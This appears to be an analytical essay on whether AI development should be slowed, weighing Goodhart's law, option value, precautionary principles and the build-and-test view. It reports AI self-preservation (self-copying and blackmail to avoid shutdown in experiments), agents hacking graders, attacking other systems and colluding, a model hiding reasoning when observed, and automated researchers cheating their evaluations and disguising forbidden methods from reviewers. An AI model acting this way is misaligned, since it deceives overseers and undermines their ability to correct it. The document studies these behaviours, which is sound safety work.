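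Their next premise is that the objective is misspecified. They argue that human preferences are vague and depend on context, that cultures disagree about what counts as truthful or ethical, and that even one person's choices break the consistency rules that a utility function requires. This argument is convincing for a system meant to satisfy human preferences in general, though it isn't a proof.

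The point about inconsistent choices is also a problem for Maier and colleagues. The theorems on Goodhart's law assume that every possible model has a definite true value $G$. If developers have no coherent $G$, the theorems don't strictly apply, and the level at which $G$ begins to fall has no exact meaning. One could repair the argument by considering only outcomes that almost any set of preferences would rank near the bottom, such as human extinction.

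Maier and colleagues then claim that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, because nobody can write down the true goal or study the tail of the discrepancy. This doesn't show that a breaking point exists. Their case that one exists relies on a separate conjecture that the regime where further optimisation does harm is a "plausible default". They reason that the discrepancy can grow in any direction the proxy leaves open, so its tail is unlikely to be thinner than the goal's.

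The claim that developers can't locate the breaking point is also too strong. Doctors have no formula for health, but they find safe doses by checking whether patients on higher doses are sicker. Developers might similarly estimate a breaking point they can't calculate, provided people can judge the results and the harm done during the search is survivable.

Maier and colleagues doubt that passing the breaking point would be survivable, because they expect capable agents to resist correction. They argue that control mechanisms block some of the routes to a high score, so optimisation favours getting round them. Developers can't simply train this tendency away, since a rule against pursuing power or self-preservation would be one more objective that they could misspecify. As evidence, they cite controlled experiments in which models tried to copy themselves elsewhere or used blackmail to avoid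 being shut down. These experiments show that models can behave this way in constructed situations, but the reward-seeking Hacker-Opus model showed no sign of trying to preserve itself. The premise that capable agents will resist correction is a contested conjecture, and most of the argument's force depends on it.

It also matters whether a system reaches the breaking point before or after it becomes too capable for people to contain. If models become visibly worse while people still control them, developers can turn back. The harm is irreversible only if people lose control first, or if the decline stays hidden until they do. Maier and colleagues argue that no one can locate either threshold in advance, but they don't establish which comes first.

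They conclude from these premises that a principled limit on optimisation is necessary, but they don't say what the limit should be or how to choose it. Setting any such limit requires not only facts about training but also a rule for choosing under uncertainty.

### Waiting before an irreversible choice

Economists developed such a rule in the 1970s for projects that would destroy natural areas. Suppose that a dam is worth 10, and that the valley it would flood will turn out to be worth either 0 or 16, with equal odds. If the planners must decide now, they should build, because the valley is worth only 8 on average. But if they can wait a year, at a cost of 1, and learn the valley's true worth, they can build if it is worth nothing and preserve it if it is worth 16. They would then get either 10 or 16, an average of 13, or 12 after the cost of waiting, which is more than the 10 from building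 at once.

If they could remove the dam and restore the valley for free, they could build immediately and change their minds later. Waiting is worthwhile here because the choice is irreversible and more information is coming. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher called the benefit of keeping such a choice open quasi-option value, and Claude Henry independently described the same "irreversibility effect". According to *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016), Arrow and Fisher accepted that the idea applies beyond environmental economics, wherever uncertainty, information and irreversibility occur together.

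*Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) finds that the prospect of better information reliably makes people choose more cautiously today only for a restricted class of preferences. The effect can fail when a choice is a matter of degree, such as how large a model to train. A developer that expects a much better safety test next year might train a larger model this year because it counts on the test to catch any problem.

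Irreversibility can also count against waiting. In climate policy, waiting means continuing to emit, and emissions can't easily be undone. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) analyzes this trade-off. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if learning is slow and tipping points may arrive fast. In AI, those who argue for restraint treat further scaling as the irreversible act. Opponents can reply that delay also has irreversible effects, because people who die before a cure arrives can't benefit from it.

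### Precaution without probabilities

The dam planners knew the odds, but precautionary principles are meant for cases where nobody does. They come in weak and strong forms. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak one, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is an argument against waiting for proof that a breaking point exists before doing anything about it. But it doesn't require anyone to slow down, and it leaves open whether slowing down would be cost-effective.

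A strong version of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until somebody shows that it is safe. The standard objection is that this forbids every option. Nobody can prove that either scaling or pausing is safe, since scaling might lead to catastrophe and so might a pause, for example if it let a more reckless developer take the lead. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, also gives little guidance when the worst outcomes are about equally bad. And if the mere possibility of disaster were enough to require precautions, people would have to act on every far-fetched disaster scenario.

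A more careful defence concerns things nobody has thought of. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses the case in which a regulator understands the consequences of one option well, while those of the other depend on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that counts only the known risks will underestimate the cost of the less familiar option. One can express this by adding a catch-all state for everything that nobody has listed. The safe option is then better if

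$$\mu\,\delta > D,$$

where $\mu$ is the weight given to the catch-all state, $\delta$ is the least advantage that the safe option would have there, and $D$ is the advantage of the risky option over all the listed states. If scaling looks better by 5 units over the foreseeable cases and the catch-all state has a weight of 0.1, restraint wins only if it is better by more than 50 units when the unforeseen happens.

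Not knowing the breaking point can justify caution, but only with an assumption about how bad the surprises are likely to be. With AI, there is some reason to expect bad ones, because most ways of exploiting a proxy are surprises and, by definition, aren't what the developer intended. But some surprises from scaling have been welcome, such as abilities that nobody trained for directly.

### A model of delay

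The value of waiting depends on four quantities. Let $p$ be the chance that the next step in scaling passes the breaking point, and $L$ the loss if it does. Let $q$ be the chance that a delay reveals the danger in time, given that the danger is real, and $c$ the cost of the delay. If the step turns out to be safe, it brings a benefit $B$. The expected values are

$$\text{go now: } (1-p)B-pL, \qquad \text{wait: } (1-p)B-p(1-q)L-c.$$

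Subtracting one from the other shows that waiting is better when

$$q\,p\,L>c.$$

The benefit $B$ drops out because the developer takes a safe step whether or not it delays, and $c$ already includes the loss from delay.

The table gives the net gain from waiting a year if the delay does 1 unit of harm and the loss is 200 units. Both numbers are invented for illustration.

| Chance $p$ that the step is harmful | $q=0$ | $q=10\%$ | $q=50\%$ | $q=90\%$ |
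|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1 | −0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 10% | −1 | +1 | +9 | +17 |
| 50% | −1 | +9 | +49 | +89 |

In the column for $q=0$, the result is −1 regardless of $p$ and $L$, because a developer who learns nothing during the year faces the same risk at the end of it and has lost $c$ by waiting. Even a modest chance of learning can make delay worthwhile. At $p=10\%$, the break-even value of $q$, which is $c/(pL)$, is only 5 percent.

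People can use the inequality without knowing $p$ or $L$ exactly, as long as they can judge whether it holds. But it assumes that research during the delay never produces a false alarm. Suppose $B$ is 30 and there is a 20 percent chance that the year's research makes a safe step look dangerous. When $p$ is 10 percent, false alarms reduce the average gain at $q=50\%$ by 5.4 units, from 9 to 3.6.

A third option is never to take the step, which is worth zero. With $B=30$ and $p=10\%$, going now is worth 7, so stopping permanently is a mistake. With $p=50\%$, going now is worth −85, so stopping is far better. Even then, if $q=50\%$ and a year of research finds nothing wrong, the chance of harm falls only to one in three, and the developer still shouldn't proceed. If the danger is great enough, being unable to learn anything from a delay is therefore a reason to stop rather than go ahead.

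A slower pace makes sense under Maier and colleagues' premises if people can learn where the breaking point is by studying models for longer, but then the breaking point is only unknown for now. If nobody can ever learn where it is, $q$ is zero and the premises can't support a slower pace. They then support either a permanent ceiling or no restraint at all, depending on how large $p$ and $L$ are.

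In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) reach a similar division from a different problem. They consider a regulator who doesn't know what a developer will learn about a technology's harms and benefits, and who wants the policy with the best worst-case outcome. One such policy is a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota. If the regulator also learns as the technology develops, a quota that changes with the regulator's beliefs gives the best worst-case outcome.

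### When delay does harm

In the simple model, the only loss from a delay with $q=0$ is its cost, but such a delay can also add to the danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model, and it depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged.

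Suppose that reaching some level of capability carries a total step hazard of 0.5, and that state hazard is 0.02 a month. A cumulative hazard $H$ gives a probability of catastrophe of $1-e^{-H}$. If reaching that level takes 18 months, $H$ is 0.86 and the probability is 58 percent. If it takes 30 months, $H$ is 1.10 and the probability is 67 percent. But if safety research in the first months halves every later hazard, the probability over 30 months falls to 42 percent, ignoring the short period before the research takes effect. Whether the extra year raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on how much safety research reduces later hazards.

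Gan calls the productivity of safety research the central unknown, since nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the hazard. In his main scenario, scaling at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Doing safety research first and then following the same full-speed path lowers that chance to 8 percent, even if the research is only slightly more productive than the minimum any policy would need to meet its commitments on both hazard and delay. The 75 percent is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, which is also the source of the scenario's other inputs. The drop from 75 to 8 percent therefore illustrates what productive safety research could achieve, but it doesn't show how productive the research would be.

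*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, draws a related distinction between waiting and paying for a limited trial. A firm that waits keeps its options but gains no skill, while a trial builds skill and still leaves the big decision for later. By analogy, a useful slowdown would resemble a long trial. But a trial is attractive because the possible loss is bounded, which may not be true of AI tests, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test at the time.

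An option is also useful only if someone is willing to use it. If a developer would take the next step whatever the research found, $q$ is effectively zero, so it makes sense to count in $q$ only the discoveries that would change what the developer does.

### Amodei on the use of extra time

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, built his case for pacing on this question in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In the terms of the model, $q$ was close to zero.

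Amodei thinks current models are different because they display the behaviour that researchers need to study. The Hacker-Opus experiment, for example, needed a model that could find hacks, understand graders and behave well when no reward was at stake. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they do.

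Two developments changed his mind. One is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, which he attributes mainly to recursive self-improvement. The other is the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody and did little economic damage. He claims that a group of similarly misaligned but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

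This argument raises the loss, $L$, and leaves the chance of misbehaviour, $p$, unchanged. If $L$ grows tenfold, the break-even value of $q$ falls to a tenth of its previous value, so delay becomes worthwhile even with a much smaller chance of learning something. The argument doesn't depend on misalignment getting worse with scale, which is a strength, because larger language models have mostly come closer to their developers' intentions on fixed tasks. But it fails if misalignment shrinks as fast as the possible damage grows. Amodei presents his botnet forecast as a worry and gives no calculation for it. Better defences, some built with AI, could also reduce the damage a given group of agents can do.

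His claim that $q$ has risen faces a problem Holden Karnofsky described in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. Karnofsky wishes AI safety research were like crash-testing cars, where a good result usually means a safe car, and explains why it may not be. He compares studying weak systems to doing medical research only on laboratory mice, much as Amodei does with bacteria. He expects that difficulty to pass as models improve. But a more capable model can hide misbehaviour from its testers, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong hid his doping for years. And a model that behaves well while people control it may behave differently once they lose control, a situation testers can't safely reproduce.

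Together these points suggest that $q$ may rise with capability and then fall, because researchers can learn little about deception from very weak models, and very strong ones may deceive them. A slowdown would then be most valuable at intermediate levels of capability. Karnofsky hopes that reading a model's internal workings directly could reveal deception that its behaviour conceals. If that succeeds, the decline in $q$ might come late or never.

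There are signs that the difficulty has already begun. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If so, more time for testing would have helped only if OpenAI had been willing to wait for an answer.

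Others accept the goal but doubt the timetable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doesn't believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. On his view, $q$ is low for a short delay and much higher for a long one, so a short delay might sacrifice a good deal and achieve little.

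What people do during a delay can also lower $p$ itself. In a sequel from November, Amodei argues that the chance of disaster isn't fixed, because it depends on how people build and govern AI. The inequality can account for this if $q$ is the share of the expected loss that a delay removes, whether researchers discover the danger and stop or fix the fault and continue. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists capability restraint as one of three factors in developing AI safely, along with progress in making systems safe and the ability to evaluate risk. The value of restraint depends largely on the other two.

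Some critics question the motives behind the call to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked the industry to slow down. *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, in The Indian Express, reports that the investor David Sacks also questioned the chief executive's motives, while the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX expressed support. A commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason for somebody outside the companies to estimate $p$ and $q$, since a company with a lead may lose less from a delay than its rivals would.

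### The employees' request for an option

Two months before Amodei's essay, employees of the frontier companies made a more limited request. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks Washington to back work across countries on the technology and institutions that would let people control how fast automated AI development goes. One version of the list has 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and John Schulman, who helped measure how language models over-optimise a reward model.

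The statement's signatories want governments and companies to have the option of delaying AI development, but they don't ask for a slowdown now, and the statement doesn't mention misspecified objectives. The option doesn't exist today because of competitive pressure and because nobody has the tools to control the pace of the whole frontier. Creating the option is easier to justify than a delay. Suppose the tools cost 0.1 units to build, and there is a 10 percent chance that later evidence will make a year's wait worth 9 units, as in the middle row of the table at $q=50\%$. The option is then worth 0.9 units, nine times its cost, even though it usually goes unused.

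Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, defend preparation on similar grounds in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They read the statement as making three implicit claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would bring serious risks, and that the ability to slow down is a good way to address them. They consider these claims uncertain enough to favour policies that would do little harm if the risks proved overblown. This reasoning assumes that governments would slow AI only when the evidence called for it. Someone who expects governments to slow AI needlessly once they are able to would expect such policies to do much more harm.

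### Laws, firms and markets

A critic can object that the argument for restraint would also justify unreasonable limits outside AI. Companies pursue profit, which is an imperfect measure of what they contribute to society. Governments pursue economic growth and schools pursue exam results, which also leave things out. Nobody can say in advance how hard people may push on any of these measures before the results turn harmful. If an unknown breaking point were enough to justify a limit, we would have to limit how efficient a company may become or how well a school may prepare its pupils.

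Societies do restrain these institutions. Companies face liability and pollution rules because their profits don't reflect the harm they do to others. But the restraints mostly target particular harms, and legislators usually add them after the harm has appeared. A critic can accept similar restraints on AI and still see no case for slowing its development in general. Supporters of slowing down therefore have to show that AI differs from a company or a school in some way that matters, and they usually point to speed, scale and irreversibility.

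A company that exploits a gap in the law normally takes months or years to do so, which gives journalists, competitors and courts time to notice. The agents in July 2026 took only hours to work out how to produce false proofs of success. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. If AI changes faster than the people correcting it can respond, they have to slow it down deliberately to get the time they normally have with companies.

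Scale matters because copies of a model share its faults. Suppose 1,000 companies each have an independent 1 percent chance of failing badly in a given year. About ten will fail, and the chance that all 1,000 do is negligible. If they all rely on one model with a 1 percent chance of a serious hidden fault, the expected number of failures is still ten, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 fail together. A society can absorb ten failures every year more easily than a thousand at once.

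The most important argument for slowing down is that a failure might be irreversible, but this argument also has the least evidence. Voters can replace a government and a bankrupt company disappears, but people who lost control of a very capable system might not get a second chance. The reward hacks observed so far have been recoverable, including those that reached other companies' computers. The prediction that later ones won't be recoverable depends on the disputed premise that capable agents resist correction.

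The differences between AI and human institutions are also a matter of degree. Before the financial crisis of 2008, many banks relied on similar measures of risk, and they then suffered large losses quickly and at the same time. Industries have driven species to extinction, which nobody can reverse. These cases suggest that some human institutions should have been restrained more, so they hardly weaken the argument for restraining AI, but they do narrow it. If speed, scale and irreversibility justify restraint, it should apply to systems that act faster than people can check them, run in very large numbers or can do damage that nobody can undo. The argument gives no reason to hold back a model that drafts letters for a clerk to read, even though its objective is imperfect too.

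## The reply that objectives are corrected by building and testing

Technical optimists usually accept that every objective is imperfect, but they deny that this is a reason to slow down. In their view, an objective only has to be good enough that its failures are visible and survivable, because developers can then correct it. Correcting it takes practice on capable models, so a slowdown would also hold back the work that makes AI safer. A delay helps only if people learn something from it, and the optimists think people learn mainly by building.

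### How the loop works

In this process, developers release a model, observe how it fails, change the objective, and train again. OpenAI did something like this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. It promised to test for flattery before later releases.

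Optimists reply that developers don't need to know in advance how hard they can optimise a proxy before it fails, because they can find out by building and testing. OpenAI optimised a poor proxy too hard and learned from the result that it had done so. Nobody needed a formula for the true goal, because users could recognise flattery.

Software can now do part of this work. *A3* by Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describes an AI agent that retrains a language model to remove a given safety failure, with little human help. The agent reduced political bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into complying with a harmful request).

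### Belrose's case against a pause

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) argues that the loop of building and testing needs ever more capable models. Nobody gets a complex system exactly right at the first attempt, so engineers have to judge how it behaves, choose a remedy and intervene. A pause in 2023 would have confined alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. Users could still trick GPT-4 into harmful answers, but she regarded that as a lack of robustness rather than misalignment, since even well-meaning people fall for tricks.

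Her assessment of GPT-4 looks too favourable now that later models cheat on programming tests and have broken into another company's systems. But those failures also support her main argument, because researchers could not have studied them in 2023's models.

Belrose also calls alignment and capabilities "almost inseparable". Reinforcement learning from human feedback turned hard-to-control text predictors into assistants that follow instructions, which made them both safer and more useful. Some might not count such methods as alignment research because they also improve capabilities, but Belrose says this overlap proves her point, since alignment research may then be unable to flourish while capabilities research is on hold. Her argument is convincing for methods that teach a model what people want, but less so for studying a model's internal workings or searching its training tasks for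 exploitable faults, because researchers can do both with existing models.

Belrose's historical evidence is the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and occasionally ran toy experiments. Belrose writes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, has since admitted that its efforts failed, and that most people now consider Stuart Russell's programme on "assistance games" largely irrelevant to modern AI. She thinks the theorists may even have done harm by spreading misleading ideas, for example that AIs will rigidly maximise a utility function.

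This record is weaker evidence than it seems. Few people worked on alignment then, so slow progress may have reflected a lack of researchers as well as a lack of capable models. The period also produced the CoastRunners boat and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described reward hacking years before language models began to do it. And a pause today would leave researchers with far better models than they had before 2020.

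The one large exception to Belrose's optimism is a fast takeoff, in which AI capabilities jump suddenly and developers have little time to see what a new system does and correct it. She attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to this case and thinks that even somewhat abrupt progress is significantly riskier than smooth progress. In 2023 she expected smooth progress, partly because each gain in capability takes disproportionately more computing power. She feared that a pause could cause a jump if hardware kept improving in the meantime.

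If Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement has recently sped up AI development, this exception matters more than it did in 2023. Belrose's reasoning would then support measures that keep the steps between models small enough to study, such as pacing.

### Whether trained networks are easy to shape

The loop also needs training to change a model in the intended way. Belrose and Quintin Pope defend this in *AI is easy to control*, which puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. Steven Byrnes (2023) quotes the essay at length in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. Their main argument is that developers can read and change every number inside a neural network. Parents can only reward, punish and set an example, because nobody can observe or adjust all the connections in a child's brain. A developer can repeatedly apply the update

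$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $L$ is the loss on the training examples and $\eta$ is a small step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ shows how the loss would respond to a change in each parameter, so each update moves all of them at once in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

In her essay on pauses, Belrose concludes that this process, called gradient descent, is almost impossible to trick. If a model were secretly planning to kill people, the circuits behind the plan would not improve its score. Gradient descent favours simple solutions that perform well, so it would tend to turn those circuits into something useful.

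The formula also shows how a plan could survive. Suppose that changing a parameter $\theta_i$ affects only what the model does in a situation that never comes up in training. Then $\partial L/\partial\theta_i=0$, and the update doesn't change that parameter. Belrose's argument therefore depends on how far a plan's circuits overlap with the circuits that training improves. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, a reply by an advocate of an AI moratorium, raises a harder case, in which a model has an unrelated goal and understands that it must score well to achieve it. Planning then raises the score, so training makes the model better at planning without changing its goal. Access to the parameters doesn't settle which case applies, because, as *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* points out, there is a large gap between having a network's parameters and understanding what they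 do.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope dispute a well-known argument for expecting hidden goals. The argument concerns schemers, models that behave well in training to serve some other aim. It holds that almost any aim would do, so there are many more possible schemers than honest models, and training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never learn anything general.

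They cite an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, about one in 100,000 of the 100 million such problems. Nearly every function that fits the examples gives wrong answers elsewhere, yet the trained network also solved problems it had not seen. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained networks to do perfectly on their training data but no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training produced a network with 98.5 percent accuracy on new data, even though these bad networks lay close to it.

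This refutes the step from "most possible networks are schemers" to "training will probably produce a schemer", but it doesn't show that schemers are unlikely. Researchers can test a network on additions it hasn't seen, whereas a schemer would do well on every test that it recognised as a test. Belrose replies, in a comment on her essay, that adopting a goal just means continuing to pursue it in new situations, so whether a network has hidden goals is an ordinary question of how it generalises. If so, experiments should answer it, and the results so far are mixed. Hacker-Opus carried its reward-seeking into new settings but seemed well behaved where no reward was at stake.

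Belrose and Pope also separate failure from catastrophe. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to cause a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They argue that it wouldn't pick a plan to blackmail the administrators into cancelling surgery, because the classifier was trained on ordinary medical plans and nothing in that training would lead it to give blackmail an extreme score. This planner has passed the breaking point in Goodhart's law, because harder optimisation has made its plans useless, but the hospital would notice and replace it. The argument is weaker for an agent that acts in the world and sees the results, as the agents in ExploitGym did, because it can discover which unusual actions raise its score.

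Byrnes thinks the optimistic case depends on future AI being trained much like current language models. He expects powerful AI to keep learning while it works, as people do. Developers could no longer reset such a system and repeat an experiment, because the system would have changed. One can reply that gradient descent would still adjust every parameter. Byrnes also doubts that an easy technical solution would be enough, because some people would fail to use it.

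### Short tasks and limited plans

Correction is easier if a model's goals end with its task, because the model then has no reason to resist retraining. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* that the future is too unpredictable for superior long-range planning to give an AI decisive power. They also argue that people can get much of the benefit of AI from systems that do short tasks with checkable results, such as proving a theorem. With the help of such systems, people should be able to compete with an AI with its own long-range goals. Barak and Edelman consider these claims more likely true than false, but not proven.

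This argument is strongest for very long plans. Suppose a plan works only if every step goes as foreseen, and that one planner foresees each step correctly 95 percent of the time and a better one 99 percent. In a ten-step plan, the weaker planner succeeds 60 percent of the time and the stronger 90 percent. At 100 steps, the weaker succeeds less than 1 percent of the time and the stronger 37 percent. At 1,000 steps, neither has a realistic chance. Better planning can therefore be a large advantage in plans of intermediate length, and a planner that revises its plan after every step can succeed over longer ones.

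Developers are also giving models longer tasks. METR's time horizons for recent models are many hours long, and an agent that works for days needs goals that last that long. The evidence on how models behave after a task ends is more encouraging, since Hacker-Opus showed no sign of pursuing reward once the task was over.

Barak has since become more worried. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that models become better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. Dishonesty and reward hacking remain unsolved. He expects progress to take many rounds of AI-assisted experiments, and rejects the idea that alignment is missing only one clever insight. He still doubts that a pause is feasible or that governments would use the time wisely.

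In March 2026, Barak wrote that the best news was that models did not scheme or collude very significantly, so developers could use some models to monitor others. He warned that if models did become schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard. Four months later, OpenAI's agents colluded during the ExploitGym test. Those agents were not monitors, so this doesn't refute him, but it makes it less safe to assume that models won't collude.

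Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rely less on the model itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because organisations adopted them slowly. They recommend making society resilient enough to absorb failures it didn't foresee. Many of the safeguards they propose are outside the model, such as limits on what a system may access and monitoring of what it does. For instance, an electricity company can deny a coding agent access to its circuit breakers, whatever the agent's objective is. Such measures make mistakes easier to survive, but they are less useful if AI spreads faster than organisations can put them in place.

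### Ten failures and their repair

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for the loop. It tested whether AI agents could find training methods that fix ten known faults: sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data, power seeking, deception, claims that a source doesn't support, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealed uncertainty.

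For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the other agents' results and a survey of earlier research, chose a method, and described it in writing before seeing how well it worked. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

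The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks (standard tests) at once. For each benchmark, the program measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}.$$

It combined these figures with a geometric mean, which drops sharply when any one of them is low. A method that closes 90, 90 and 5 percent of the gaps on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 62 percent but a geometric mean of only 34 percent. This matters because the benchmarks are proxies too. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

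Chen and colleagues took other precautions against gaming. The agents never saw the test questions and could not train the model to imitate a stronger one. The researchers checked whether each improvement carried over to a further benchmark hidden from the agents. They also used Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations to provoke misbehaviour.

The top-ranked method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The methods chosen for further testing did better in almost all of the Petri conversations and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that,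 on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The agents could learn from each result, while the people could not revise the ideas they submitted. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky measurements. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would overstate its method's performance by about 8 points. The hidden benchmark and Petri are better evidence because the agents did not optimise for them.

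A smaller experiment tested whether one generation of AI can help align the next, a process Belrose and Pope expect to continue indefinitely. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But the score came from the kind of Petri audit that Sonnet was optimising for, so this result is weaker evidence than the main study's results, which came from hidden benchmarks.

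The automated researchers sometimes gamed their objective. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent reran an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. In others, an agent copied a benchmark's format or tried to disguise a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more reward-seeking automated researcher might manipulate the evaluation itself.

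The check on side effects was lenient. A method failed only if the retrained model's 95 percent confidence interval on a capability test lay entirely below the original model's. On a 500-question test with a score near 60 percent, the score could fall by about 8 points before the method failed. The tests covered only mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, so damage to other skills could go unnoticed. The study also didn't examine whether the repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that made OpenAI's o3 more responsive to its grader.

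An earlier version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", which describes the result more accurately. The agents repaired faults that people had already identified and learned to measure.

### What the loop can miss

Developers cannot correct a fault that their tests do not reveal. Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which tests can reveal 90, and each round of retraining removes half of the visible ones. After five rounds, about three visible faults remain, and the measured improvement is 97 percent. But the ten hidden faults also remain, so the true improvement is 87 percent. If one in 20 of the apparent repairs only taught the model to conceal the fault, about 14 hidden faults remain and the true improvement is 83 percent. The model is still much safer than before, but its developers cannot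 detect most of the remaining faults.

A model can learn to hide cheating without planning to. If a monitor penalises visible cheating, training rewards any change that lowers the penalty, whether the model stops cheating or hides it. Golechha and colleagues found a similar case, in which a model cheated while its reasoning looked honest, though optimists can answer that the researchers did catch it.

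The loop of building and testing also requires that people survive the mistakes. *The benefits and risks of optimism about AI safety* distinguishes optimism that helps from optimism that endangers, and gives its author's own career as an example of the helpful kind. He sent his first children's book to 20 publishers, got 20 rejections and went on to write more novels. Trial and error works well when people can try again after an error, as he did, but it fails if the first serious error is final. Belrose doesn't dispute this, but she thinks developers will usually get more than one try, because each system will be only modestly more powerful than the last.

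The remaining worry, which Chen and colleagues raise themselves, is speed. Their agents could try about 150 methods because each training run took half an hour. But some faults may appear only when an agent works for days. If each attempt took three days, five agents working in parallel would need about three months for the same search. Chen and colleagues therefore think alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. They suggest training a model to predict which methods will work, so that researchers run long experiments only on the most promising ones.

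### What would decide between the two sides

Some optimists complain that their opponents make no testable claims. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* says this of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that powerful AI would kill everyone. But at least the disagreement about whether building and testing will correct an AI's objectives can be tested by experiment.

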